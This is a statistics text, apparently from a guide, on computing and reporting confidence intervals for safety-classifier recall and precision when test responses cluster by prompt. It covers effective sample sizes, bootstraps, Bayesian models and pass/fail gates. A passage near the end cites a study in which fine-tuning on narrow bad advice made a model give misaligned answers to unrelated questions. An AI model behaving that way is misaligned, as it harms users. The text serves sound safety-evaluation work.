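Suppose a team tests a second classifier on the same 40 prompts. It misses the same five harmful responses as the first classifier, all to one prompt, and all five harmful responses to another prompt. Its recall is 50/60, or 0.833, which is 0.083 lower than the first classifier's. The Wilson intervals are 0.819 to 0.964 for the first classifier and 0.720 to 0.907 for the second. Their overlap doesn't show how uncertain the difference is, because the team tested both classifiers on the same prompts.

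To find an interval for the difference, we put both classifiers' counts in each prompt's row. In every resample, we compute both recalls from the same drawn rows and save the difference. The prompt that both classifiers missed lowers both recalls equally, so it doesn't affect the difference. The prompt that only the second classifier missed contributes 1/12 to the difference each time it appears.

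| How the resamples are drawn | 95% interval for the difference in recall |
|---|---|
| Same prompts for both classifiers | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Separate prompts for each classifier | -0.17 to 0.33 |

The paired interval is half as wide. Its lower end is exactly zero because the second classifier did no better than the first on any prompt in the set, so it can't come out ahead in any resample. More than a third of resamples show no difference. The entire comparison depends on one prompt, so this interval doesn't rule out the second classifier being better.

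Pairing helps only when the classifiers tend to fail on the same prompts. If each had missed one prompt, but not the same one, paired and unpaired resampling would both give an interval of -0.25 to 0.25. The procedure for a difference in precision is the same, except that the number of flags in each resample can differ between the classifiers.

When Nguyen and colleagues combined the errors found by all six of their models, recall rose to 83.3%, 11.7 percentage points above the best single model. Their bootstrap over papers gave an interval of 8.1 to 15.1 points for this gain. A rough calculation that treats the two recalls as independent and combines their separate intervals gives a wider range, about 5 to 18 points.

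Starace also compared three scaffolds (the software that runs a model as an agent) on the same redrawn questions. The main statistic was the gap between the most and least accurate scaffold for each model. Starace calls the result for GPT-5.5 on the harder questions borderline because the interval for its gap only narrowly excludes zero, but an interval above zero is weak evidence of a real difference here. The gap between the highest and lowest of three scores can never be negative, and it will be positive in almost every resample even if the scaffolds are equally good. A team comparing several classifiers should choose the pairs it cares about beforehand and compute a signed difference for each, so that the interval can fall on either side of zero.

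## Repairing the interval when prompts are few or errors absent

Suppose the classifier in the worked example had caught all 60 harmful responses. Every bootstrap resample would then have a recall of 1, so the bootstrap interval would run from 1 to 1. The Wilson formula gives a lower limit of 0.940 if we count 60 independent responses and 0.758 if we count only 12 prompts.

The right answer probably lies between those two values, but we can't estimate where from the data. With no misses, the grouped and ungrouped variances are both zero, so the design effect is zero divided by zero.

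Sets with few prompts often contain no misses. If a classifier catches either all or none of the responses to each harmful prompt, and catches 90% of prompts, 28% of sets with 12 harmful prompts will contain no misses.

### How often the unrepaired intervals fail

We can calculate coverage exactly for this all-or-nothing classifier because only the number of prompts it misses, out of 12, varies. The true recall is 0.90, and each prompt has five harmful responses.

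| Nominal 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Wilson on 60 responses | 61% |
| Prompt-group bootstrap | 71% |
| Wilson on 12 prompts | 97% |

Nearly all of the bootstrap's failures occur on sets with no misses. In this extreme case, grouping by prompt recovers only part of the lost coverage, but counting prompts does much better.

Even when there are some misses, the bootstrap can redraw only the prompts in the held-out set, so it can't produce kinds of prompt that the set lacks. Suppose one harmful prompt in twenty is written in a cipher that the classifier can't read. Then 54% of random sets of 12 harmful prompts will contain no such prompt, and resampling can't add one.

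Even without rare kinds of prompt, the percentile interval tends to be too narrow when there are few groups. The spread of the resamples is too small, by a factor of $\sqrt{11/12}$ with 12 groups. The interval also isn't widened to account for the uncertainty in estimating that spread from so few groups. For roughly normal data, the two effects together make the interval about 15% too narrow with 12 groups and 3% with 50.

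Anglin measured the effect on classifier metrics in a simulation with texts grouped by person. The population had 2,000 people with 60 texts each. Each person had their own probability of a correct classification (mean 0.90, standard deviation 0.10), which makes the intraclass correlation about 0.1. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with about 3 texts each in one condition and about 30 in the other, and repeated this 1,000 times for each number of people.

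With about 30 texts per person, the ungrouped Agresti-Coull interval had coverage of only about 65%. This is close to the 66% expected from a design effect of 4.2, which follows from a correlation of 0.11 and groups of 30. The plain cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage, and it was below 90% with fewer than 20 people. With about 3 texts per person, ignoring the groups lowered coverage much less, and a bootstrap that redrew individual texts averaged about 92%.

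In a separate test, Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole population instead of choosing people first. The ungrouped intervals then had coverage of about 95% at several levels of correlation. This agrees with Abadie and colleagues' argument that a random sample of individual examples doesn't need grouping.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 grouped questions. They compared ordinary and clustered versions of the normal-approximation interval, the bootstrap and a Bayesian interval, along with ungrouped Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals. Only the Bayesian interval that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every size. Miller's clustered standard error did not fix the normal-approximation interval on small datasets.

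Observations within a group were much more alike in their simulation than in Anglin's. They set the differences between groups with a parameter drawn from a distribution that implies an average intraclass correlation of about 0.6. The correlation in safety classifier data could be near that value or Anglin's, depending on how similar the responses to each prompt are.

### Wilson with the effective sample size

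The simplest repair is the one in *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, which keeps the Wilson formula and replaces the number of responses with the effective sample size. We can get this size directly from the grouped variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\text{Var}(\hat p)} = \frac{0.0764}{0.00637} = 12$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ then goes into the Wilson formula, with $s = n_{\text{eff}}\,\hat p$ successes and $f = n_{\text{eff}}(1-\hat p)$ failures, which don't have to be whole numbers. Here $s = 11$ and $f = 1$.

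The repaired interval for recall is 0.646 to 0.985. The bootstrap interval was 0.75 to 1.00, so the repair lowers both ends and excludes a recall of 1.

For precision, the design effect of 1.33 gives an effective sample size of 45 and an interval of 0.800 to 0.968, only slightly wider than the ungrouped interval of 0.819 to 0.964.

The effective size should come from the grouped variance rather than from the shortcut $1 + (m-1)\rho$, which Anglin uses with the average group size. For precision in the worked example, where group size is related to accuracy, the shortcut would give an effective size of 16 and an interval of 0.690 to 0.982.

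Survey statisticians have used effective sample sizes this way for decades, because national surveys also sample people in groups. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* tests seven such intervals as alternatives to the Wald interval, which the American Community Survey uses.

Software may not choose the better interval automatically. According to SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, the default limits for a proportion are Wald limits, even when the software accounts for the sample design. Users have to request Wilson limits.

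The calculated effective size is unusable in two situations. The first is when there are no errors, which leaves it undefined, as noted above. A cautious choice is then to use the number of prompts, which assumes that responses to the same prompt always agree. A team with a good estimate of the intraclass correlation from an earlier, similar test could calculate the effective size from that instead. With 12 prompts, five responses each and no misses, a correlation of 0.5 gives an effective size of 20 and a lower limit of 0.839.

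The calculated effective size can also be larger than the number of responses. If the five misses had fallen on five different prompts, recall would still be 55/60, but the effective size would be 94, and the interval would be narrower than for independent responses. This is usually chance, because a dozen prompts give a poor estimate of the variance. The team should use 60 unless it has a good reason to expect a negative correlation between responses to the same prompt.

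### Correcting for the number of prompts

When we use an effective size of 12, we treat the grouped variance as known exactly, although we estimated it from 12 prompts. Statisticians usually correct for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger value from the t distribution. That value depends on the degrees of freedom, which here are the number of groups minus the number of strata. With 12 harmful prompts in one stratum, there are 11 degrees of freedom and the value is 2.20.

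The correction shrinks the effective size by the square of the ratio:

$$n^*_{\text{eff}} = n_{\text{eff}} \times \left(\frac{1.96}{t}\right)^2 = 12 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{2.20}\right)^2 = 9.5$$

The rest of the Wilson calculation stays the same, including $z = 1.96$. The interval for recall becomes 0.606 to 0.987. For precision, 16 prompts have flags, so there are 15 degrees of freedom. The effective sample size falls from 45 to 38, and the interval is 0.786 to 0.970.

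For recall, count only the 12 harmful prompts, not all 40. Using 39 degrees of freedom would almost remove the correction.

Graubard and Korn (1998) gave an earlier version of the correction in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*. They adapted the exact binomial interval to health survey estimates such as HIV prevalence. In limited simulations, their interval had better coverage than intervals based on a normal approximation. They used a t value in both the numerator and the denominator. Dean and Pagano (2015) proposed 1.96 for the numerator, and Anglin follows them. The choice hardly matters in the worked example, where the older version gives an effective size of 9.9 and a lower limit of 0.614.

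In Anglin's simulation, with 20 people and about 30 texts each, the correction raised the Agresti-Coull interval's coverage from 93.0% with the effective size alone to 94.7%. The corrected Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals had coverage close to 95% in both conditions. The Wald interval had poor coverage with about 3 texts per person, even with the same adjustments. With 30 texts per person and fewer than 10 people, the corrected Agresti-Coull interval was wider than the intervals from the other methods.

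The corrected interval also depends strongly on how the misses are spread across prompts. With all five misses on one prompt, the lower limit is 0.606. If they had been on five different prompts, the capped effective size of 60 would shrink to 47.6, and the interval would be 0.804 to 0.967.

### Adding a pseudo-prompt to the bootstrap

Anglin's repair for the collapsed bootstrap interval is to add an invented group containing one success and one failure before resampling. For a safety classifier, this is a pseudo-prompt:

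1. Add a row to the table for a prompt with one true positive and one false negative (for recall), or one true positive and one false positive (for precision). For F1, add a row with one of each of the four outcomes.
2. Draw as many rows as the enlarged table has, so 13 instead of 12 for recall.
3. Compute the metric from each resample and take the percentiles as usual.

The point estimate stays at 55/60, because the pseudo-prompt affects only the interval. The pseudo-prompt works like the Agresti-Coull rule, but adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure instead of two of each. Anglin also tried adding two of each for independent texts, which often made the upper end of the interval too low.

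For recall in the worked example, an exact calculation gives an interval of 0.712 to 1.000, a little wider than the plain bootstrap's 0.750 to 1.000. Anglin compared one-stage and two-stage bootstraps with this added group included, and found that samples with about 30 texts per person still needed the second stage.

The pseudo-prompt helps much less when responses to the same prompt always agree. With 12 perfect prompts, the repaired interval runs from 0.946 to 1.000. Its lower limit is higher than the 0.940 obtained by treating all 60 responses as independent. The pseudo-prompt adds only one failed response, whereas a real missed prompt would add five. For the all-or-nothing classifier with a true recall of 0.90, coverage stays at 71% because the interval still excludes 0.90 whenever the set contains no missed prompts.

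Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of about 0.1 in Anglin's simulation, so it didn't test a classifier that catches either all or none of a prompt's responses. A natural fix is to add two full-sized pseudo-prompts, one with five catches and one with five misses. With no observed misses, the lower limit falls to 0.786, and coverage for the all-or-nothing classifier rises to 97%. Anglin didn't test this fix, and it may make the interval needlessly wide when responses to the same prompt are only weakly correlated.

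### A Bayesian model with groups

Bowyer and colleagues model the differences between groups directly. Applied to recall, their model gives every harmful prompt its own probability $\theta_g$ that the classifier catches a response to it. These probabilities vary around an overall recall $\theta$:

$$\theta_g \sim \text{Beta}(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta))$$

The parameter $d$ controls how much prompts differ. If $d$ is large, all prompts have nearly the same probability. If $d$ is close to zero, the classifier catches almost everything on some prompts and almost nothing on others. The intraclass correlation is $1/(1+d)$.

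Given $\theta$ and $d$, the number of catches on a prompt follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial distribution whose success probability varies between groups. The calculation is short:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from their prior distributions. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform distribution for $\theta$ and a Gamma(1, 1) distribution for $d$.
2. For each pair, compute the beta-binomial probability of each prompt's observed count, and multiply these together. The product is the pair's weight.
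3. Redraw 10,000 values of $\theta$ with replacement, choosing each in proportion to its weight.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Their code for this is about a dozen lines of Python and runs in a fraction of a second. With hundreds of prompts, most pairs get negligible weight, so the code must use more draws.

For recall in the worked example, numerical integration gives an interval of about 0.69 to 0.99, or about 0.82 to 1.00 with no misses. The method needs no special rule for a perfect score, because the prior still allows for prompts that the classifier would miss.

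As with independent data, the main simulation favoured the Bayesian method by drawing true values from the method's own priors. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with true values concentrated around 0.5, 0.83 or 0.17, and then with true values fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Coverage was still close to ideal, but these variants changed only the distribution of $\theta$. They still drew $d$ from the distribution the method assumes, so we know less about how the method performs when its prior for the similarity between responses is wrong.

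For precision, $\theta$ in this model is the average over prompts, so the interval in the worked example would be centred near 0.7, far below the pooled precision of 0.917. A team that wants the usual pooled precision should use the Wilson interval with an effective size instead.

### An exact interval on prompts

With very few prompts, a team can reduce each prompt to one success or failure and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval. In the worked example, 11 of 12 prompts are successes, which gives an interval of 0.615 to 0.998. If all 12 prompts were successes, the interval would be 0.735 to 1.000.

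This is easy when the classifier catches all or none of the responses to each prompt. When results are mixed, there are two ways to do it:

- Pick one harmful response per prompt at random and discard the rest. The remaining responses are independent if the prompts are, so the method keeps its guaranteed coverage for the average recall over prompts. The result depends on which responses were picked, so the team should fix the random seed in advance.
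- Count a prompt as a success only if the classifier caught every harmful response to it. The lower limit is then a cautious one for the average recall over prompts, because that average can't be lower than the share of prompts with a perfect score. The upper limit has no such interpretation.

Both options discard information. If responses to the same prompt are only weakly correlated, 12 prompts with five responses each contain considerably more information than 12 independent observations. But with either option, the team doesn't have to estimate that correlation from only 12 prompts.

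The table compares the methods for recall. "No misses" means that the classifier caught all 60 responses.

| Method | One prompt missed | No misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson on 60 responses | 0.819 to 0.964 | 0.940 to 1.000 |
| Plain prompt-group bootstrap | 0.750 to 1.000 | 1.000 to 1.000 |
| Bootstrap with a two-response pseudo-prompt | 0.712 to 1.000 | 0.946 to 1.000 |
| Bootstrap with two full-sized pseudo-prompts | 0.643 to 1.000 | 0.786 to 1.000 |
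| Bayesian model with groups | about 0.69 to 0.99 | about 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Wilson, effective size 12 | 0.646 to 0.985 | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Exact interval on 12 prompts | 0.615 to 0.998 | 0.735 to 1.000 |
| Wilson, corrected size 9.5 | 0.606 to 0.987 | 0.712 to 1.000 |

### Which method to prefer

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for an average score unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The central limit theorem gives a standard error when there are many questions, and the clustered version of that error accounts for groups. This point is fair for large benchmarks like Miller's examples, which had between 250 and 1,045 clusters. At that size, the bootstrap would give much the same interval but take more computing.

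The simple formula fails in the worked example, which has only 12 harmful prompts. The recall of 0.917 plus or minus 1.96 clustered standard errors gives an interval of 0.760 to 1.073, but recall can't exceed 1. With no misses, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. Miller's argument against the bootstrap therefore doesn't make the simple formula a good substitute in a small held-out set, where both methods work poorly.

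Bowyer and colleagues argue against using the central limit theorem for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, though they don't give a strict cutoff. They prefer Bayesian intervals for grouped data, partly because they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method designed for it. The Wilson interval with an effective sample size is one, but they didn't include it in their comparison.

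Anglin recommends corrected analytic intervals when each person contributes many texts, and the bootstrap with an added pseudo-person when each contributes only about three. Anglin's simulation didn't include a Bayesian model with groups. These recommendations conflict less with those of Bowyer and colleagues than they seem to, because neither study tested the other's preferred method and the two used very different correlations.

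No method is settled for the smallest samples. Short (2019), in *Confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for a single proportion*, finds that the coverage of intervals for grouped data could be improved when samples are small, and proposes an interval with a continuity correction, which adjusts for counts being whole numbers.

For precision and recall, the corrected Wilson interval seems the best default. It can be computed in a spreadsheet, it works when group size is related to accuracy, and it did well in the simulation closest to this problem. The Bayesian model is a good alternative for recall, especially when the classifier has no misses. The bootstrap is the practical choice for F1 and for comparing two classifiers, where the Wilson formula doesn't apply directly.

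The number of prompts needed to do without these repairs depends on how close the metric is to 1. In simulations by Hong and colleagues with strongly correlated groups, the uncorrected clustered interval for recall had coverage of 92% to 94% with 50 groups and 94% to 95% with 100. The true recall was 0.7 or 0.8, so a classifier with a recall of 0.95 would need more groups. Hong and colleagues suggest a stricter significance level when groups are few.

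The cutoffs below are therefore rough. "Prompts" means only those that contribute to the metric: prompts with harmful responses for recall, and prompts with flagged responses for precision.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Errors observed | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Any number | Any number | Exact interval on prompts, which will be very wide |
| 10 to 50 | Any number | None | Wilson or exact interval on the number of prompts, or the Bayesian model for recall |
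| 10 to 50 | About 3 | Some | Corrected Wilson, or a prompt-group bootstrap with a pseudo-prompt if the correlation is low |
| 10 to 50 | About 30 | Some | Corrected Wilson, or a two-stage bootstrap with a pseudo-prompt for F1 |
| 50 to 200 | Any number | Few or none | Corrected Wilson, using the number of prompts as the effective size if there are no errors |
| 50 to 200 | Any number | Errors on many prompts | Corrected Wilson or the plain prompt-group bootstrap |
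| More than 200 | Any number | Errors on many prompts | Plain prompt-group bootstrap or Miller's clustered standard error |

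## Reporting the intervals beside the point estimates

A published recall of 0.917 could mean that the classifier caught 11 of 12 harmful responses, 55 of 60 or 550 of 600. Even if a paper reports the count as 55 of 60, readers can't tell whether the harmful responses came from 12 prompts or from 60. The lower end of the corrected Wilson interval would be about 0.82 with 60 prompts, compared with 0.61 with 12.

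### What to publish with each figure

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret or recompute an interval, with entries for the worked example. The last three entries are assumptions, since the example doesn't specify them.

| Item | Entry for the worked example |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | 55 true positives, 5 false negatives, 5 false positives, 135 true negatives |
| Prompts behind each denominator | 12 for recall, 16 for precision |
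| Prompts with at least one error | 1 for recall, 5 for precision |
| Share of harmful examples | 30% |
| Interval method | Wilson with an effective sample size, corrected for the number of prompts |
| Unit treated as independent | The prompt, with all its responses |
| Confidence level | 95%, two-sided |
| Number of resamples | None for this method; 10,000 and the random seed for a bootstrap |
| Threshold | Fixed on other prompts before the test |
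| Labels | Two people, working from a written definition of harm |
| Source of the prompts | Written by red-teamers for this test |

Readers can compute the ordinary Wilson interval from the raw counts, but they need the counts for each prompt to compute the prompt-group bootstrap interval. A team can publish these in a table with one row per prompt and leave out the prompt text, so that readers can rerun the bootstrap without seeing any harmful prompts.

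Reporting the number of prompts with errors takes little space and is often informative. Five misses on one prompt suggest a specific gap that the team can investigate, while five misses spread across five prompts look more like a general miss rate.

A report should specify whether each confidence level refers to a one-sided or two-sided interval. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces no harmful output on 520 independent prompts. The 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57% for a one-sided interval and 0.71% for a two-sided one.

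Kaur also proposes a longer template for tests that find no harmful outputs. It includes exact whole-number counts, the number of responses per prompt, the intraclass correlation and the effective sample size. The number of harmful outcomes must use the same unit as the sample size, so researchers can't divide the number of harmful prompts by the number of responses.

### A table row and a sentence

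For a model card or a paper, the main results fit in a short table:

| Metric | Estimate | Count | Prompts | 95% interval, grouped by prompt | 95% Wilson interval if examples were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.917 | 55 of 60 | 12 | 0.606 to 0.987 | 0.819 to 0.964 |
| Precision, at 30% harmful | 0.917 | 55 of 60 | 16 | 0.786 to 0.970 | 0.819 to 0.964 |

In running text, the recall result could read: "The classifier flagged 55 of 60 harmful responses to 12 prompts (recall 0.917, 95% interval 0.606 to 0.987, grouped by prompt), and all five misses came from one prompt."

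A team that prefers the plain bootstrap should also say whether it redrew the harmful and harmless prompts separately or together.

Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, because that interval requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations, a regression method for correlated data. The objection is weaker for the Wilson interval, which is already a variance-based approximation with no exact coverage guarantee.

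### Which interval to put first

When the claim is about new prompts, the grouped interval should come first, because many readers will look at only one range and only the grouped interval accounts for the small number of prompts.

The Wilson interval is still worth a column because readers can check it from the counts and compare it with the many published intervals that ignore grouping. Comparing it with the grouped interval also shows how much the grouping matters. The grouped interval is 2.6 times as wide as the Wilson interval for recall but only 1.3 times as wide for precision.

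There is a reasonable case for showing only the grouped interval. If a report gives two intervals for the same metric, readers can choose the one they like, and some will assume that the true value lies in the overlap. If the team sampled prompts and wants to make a claim about new ones, the Wilson interval doesn't measure the uncertainty in that claim. Anyone who wants the Wilson interval can compute it from "55 of 60".

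A sensible compromise is to show both intervals in the full results table and only the prompt-group bootstrap interval in the abstract, the summary or a deployment decision. But if the team drew its examples independently from a month of logs and is describing that month's traffic, the Wilson interval should be the main one.

### How recent studies report grouped data

Three studies from 2026 handle the choice differently. None tests a safety classifier, but all three compute proportions from repeated responses to the same prompts.

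*Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) audits about 37,000 runs in which AI assistants recommended brands. It treats the Wilson interval as a "descriptive complement" and relies on a prompt-level bootstrap to decide whether models really differ. In one part of the audit, with 50 prompts and 750 runs per model configuration, the bootstrap redrew the prompts 1,000 times.

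However, their main table of recommendation rates has only Wilson intervals. When a leading brand turned up in one model's search results or answer, the model recommended it 29.4% of the time, with an interval of 28.9% to 29.9%. That interval is calculated from tens of thousands of pairs of runs and brands, but the audit had only 215 prompts. If every pair from the same prompt agreed and all 215 prompts contributed equally, the interval would be about 24% to 36%. The real uncertainty is probably between the two.

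Jack and colleagues warn in their methods section that the Wilson intervals are too narrow when results from the same prompt are alike. But in the introduction they describe their numbers as conservative, partly because each headline proportion has a Wilson interval. A reader who skips the methods section could easily be misled, which is a good reason to label the intervals in the table itself.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, computed Wilson and bootstrap intervals and plotted the wider of the two. They tested how deeply four language models reason about an opponent in four games. Their bootstrap resampled whole cells, where a cell is one combination of game, test condition and reasoning depth. The bootstrap intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals for individual models, and 7.6 times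 as wide for the pooled result.

Plotting the wider interval avoids overconfidence, but Abadie and colleagues call this rule a misconception. Zhang and Sarkar chose the games and depths themselves and ran every combination. To support a claim about those games, they could keep every cell and resample the trials within it, as with the closed menu of prompts. A claim about strategic games in general would rest on a sample of four games, and resampling about 160 cells makes that sample look much larger than it is.

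*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the prompt as the unit of inference and reports both results when a finer unit would give a different one. Nadaf fine-tuned a language model on narrow bad advice and measured how often it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In one test, a judge model rated 27.7% of 2,100 answers as misaligned, with a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. A Wilson interval that treats the answers as independent would be 25.8% to 29.7%, less than a third as wide.

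A change to the fine-tuning then removed all misaligned answers across the 83 test prompts. A Wilson interval based on 83 prompts has an upper limit of 4.4%. Treating the 2,100 answers as independent would lower that limit to 0.2%. If a report gave only "0.0%", without the number of prompts or an interval, readers couldn't tell which misalignment rates the test rules out.

Developers' safety reports have often left out information more basic than intervals. In a preliminary review of nine AI developer documents published between 2023 and May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents described how strongly results from the same prompt were correlated. Later reports may be more complete.

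### Four harmful prompts out of 328

One of the nine documents is Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2. According to Kaur, the card reports a test on 328 held-out prompts. On four of them, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% interval for the per-prompt rate is 0.33% to 3.09%, and the Wilson interval is 0.48% to 3.09%.

The test sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. It reports only that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. Kaur concludes that nobody can calculate the per-response rate from the card.

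The published figures limit the observed per-response rate if we assume that a prompt counted as harmful when at least one of its five responses was harmful. One prompt then had two or three harmful responses, and the other three prompts had between one and five each. The total would be between 5 and 18, which gives a rate between 0.30% and 1.10%. If a prompt counted only when its responses were harmful on average, some of the other 324 prompts could also have drawn harmful responses, and the total could exceed 18.

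Kaur argues that the per-response rate is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses. That is right for a user who asks once, but for an attacker who can retry a prompt five times, the chance that at least one response is harmful may be more relevant. A team can easily publish both figures. In the worked example, the classifier caught 55 of 60 harmful responses, and caught every harmful response to 11 of 12 prompts.

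### Labels, thresholds and new kinds of input

Some errors affect every resample equally, so they don't widen the interval.

Labelling errors are one example. Suppose a reviewer decides the five missed responses in the worked example were harmless. Recall becomes 55/55, or 1. If the reviewer instead decides all five responses to one unflagged harmless prompt were harmful, recall drops to 55/65, or 0.846. Changing the judgment about a single prompt can therefore move recall by more than 0.07 in either direction.

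A team with two sets of labels can publish recall under each. If a language model did the labelling, the team should say which model and how often people agreed with it. Zhang and Sarkar list using a single model as judge as a limitation of their study, because any mistake it makes affects the results.

Tuning the threshold on the held-out set also biases the estimate. Suppose each of the 12 harmful prompts has one score, shared by its five responses, and the team sets the threshold just below the second-lowest score. Recall is then 11/12, or 0.917, whatever the classifier's quality. The score of a thirteenth prompt from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 13 scores, so it has a 2/13 chance of falling below the threshold, and the expected recall on new prompts is 11/13, or 0.846. The bootstrap doesn't correct this bias, because it keeps the chosen threshold and its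 resampled recalls center on 0.917.

The choice of threshold can matter even when the team fixes it in advance. Nadaf's judge model rated answers from 0 to 100 but used only about ten distinct values. Nadaf observes that a rate based on a cutoff of 30 mostly counted how often the judge model output one particular number. With scores this coarse, a small change to the threshold could change the rate greatly or not at all. It helps to report the counts at neighbouring thresholds too, and to state which threshold the team chose beforehand.

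An interval also applies only to inputs like those in the held-out set. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average text similarity of about 0.18 to each other but only about 0.06 to the user queries. Because the queries represent ordinary use, the benchmark prompts could still resemble those of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with.

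Changing the questions can change the result by much more than the width of an interval. Nadaf cites Betley and colleagues, who found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but 6% on a broader set of 48.

The same can happen to recall when the mix of prompts changes. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful responses in English and 60% in other languages, its recall is 0.93 when 5% of the harmful responses are in other languages and 0.81 when 40% are. Reporting recall for each language lets a reader calculate recall for a different mix. It doesn't help with languages or attack styles that the held-out set lacks.

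### Precision at other harm rates

To convert the worked example's precision of 0.917 from a 30% harm rate to the rate in ordinary traffic, a team needs the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless responses that the classifier flags. Here it is 5/140, or 0.036. If $\pi$ is the share of responses that are harmful, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \pi}{\text{recall} \times \pi + \text{false positive rate} \times (1-\pi)}$$

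With $\pi = 0.01$, the precision is $0.00917/(0.00917 + 0.03536) = 0.206$. The classifier is the same, but it now has far more harmless responses to flag by mistake.

| Share of responses that are harmful | Precision | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.917 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 3.56%, as in the Mishra test set | 0.49 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.025 | 39 |

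At a 1% harm rate, precision is far below the lower end of either interval computed at 30%. Those intervals account for sampling error but not for a change in the harm rate.

The converted figure needs its own interval, which the prompt-group bootstrap can provide with a small change. Each resample redraws the 12 harmful and 28 harmless prompts separately, and its recall and false positive rate go into the formula with the new harm rate. For a harm rate of 1%, the estimate is 0.21 and the exact 95% percentile limits are about 0.12 and 0.54.

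Most of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because the held-out set has only five false alarms. If we hold that rate at 5/140 and vary recall over its grouped interval, from 0.606 to 0.987, precision at 1% prevalence ranges only from 0.15 to 0.22. Adding harmless prompts will usually improve an estimate of precision on ordinary traffic more than adding harmful ones.

The conversion also assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same in deployment. Red-teamers often make their harmless prompts look suspicious, so a classifier may raise fewer false alarms on everyday requests. The best source for the false positive rate is therefore a sample of real harmless traffic, reported with its own counts and interval.

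## Deciding whether a classifier passes, and how many prompts that takes

Suppose a team will deploy the classifier in the worked example only if its recall is at least 0.80. It caught 55 of 60 harmful responses, so the point estimate of 0.917 is well above the threshold. But those responses came from only 12 prompts, and whether the classifier passes depends on how the team's safety gate accounts for this.

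### Pass, fail or too little evidence

The simplest gate compares the point estimate with the threshold. If the true recall equals the threshold, the classifier passes about half the time, and a larger held-out set doesn't change that.

A stricter rule requires the lower confidence limit to reach the threshold. *READY or Not* uses this rule with a one-sided 95% limit on an agent's reliability and a threshold of 0.76 in its main comparison.

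A gate can also have three outcomes. The classifier passes if the lower limit reaches the threshold and fails if the upper limit is below it. If the threshold lies between the two limits, the result is "too little evidence". *RubricWorld* (2026), which tests edits to the rubrics that language-model graders follow, similarly marks a requirement as unsupported when the sample is so small that even a perfect result couldn't meet it.

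The extra outcome is useful because a team should improve a classifier that fails, but collect more prompts if the held-out set is too small to tell whether it passes. The team shouldn't deploy yet in either case. *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions* (2026) takes the same approach to choosing forecasting models. Its protocol gives a diagnostic label to any case that doesn't meet every condition, and it never treats missing evidence as a sign of safety.

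### Why a gate needs a one-sided limit

A gate wrongly passes a classifier when the lower limit reaches the threshold but the true recall is below it, so the upper limit doesn't affect this error. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error rate at each end, so a gate that uses its lower limit is stricter than "95%" suggests. A one-sided 95% lower limit allows the full 5% error rate at the lower end.

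This limit equals the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval. In the Wilson formula, 1.645 replaces 1.96, which raises the lower limit in the worked example from 0.819 to 0.839. A gate with three outcomes can use both ends of the 90% interval, with a 5% error rate for passing and 5% for failing.

*SafeStart* (2026) applies the same rule to an upper limit. It studies a way of running a language model with fewer of its internal components active, which saves computation but can make the model less safe. SafeStart counts as no less safe than the original model if the upper end of a 90% interval for the change in unsafe responses is below 3 percentage points. The paper describes this as a one-sided test at the 5% level.

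### A recall gate of 0.80 in the worked example

The table applies five rules to the 55 catches out of 60. The last column gives the chance that a classifier with a true recall of exactly 0.80 would pass on another set of 12 harmful prompts, assuming it catches either all five responses to a prompt or none of them.

| Rule | Value compared with 0.80 | Decision | Chance of passing at a true recall of 0.80 |
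|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.917 | Pass | 56% |
| One-sided Wilson limit, 60 responses | 0.839 | Pass | 27% |
| 5th percentile of the prompt-group bootstrap | 0.75 | Too little evidence | 7% |
| One-sided Wilson limit, corrected for grouping | 0.67 | Too little evidence | 0% |
| One-sided exact limit, 12 prompts | 0.66 | Too little evidence | 0% |

The Wilson rule passes any set with 11 or 12 caught prompts and no others. With a true recall of 0.80, the chance of this is

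$$0.8^{12} + 12 \times 0.8^{11} \times 0.2 = 0.069 + 0.206 = 0.275$$

The false-pass rate is therefore 27%, not the 5% that the team intended. Even a classifier with a true recall of 0.70 would pass 8.5% of the time.

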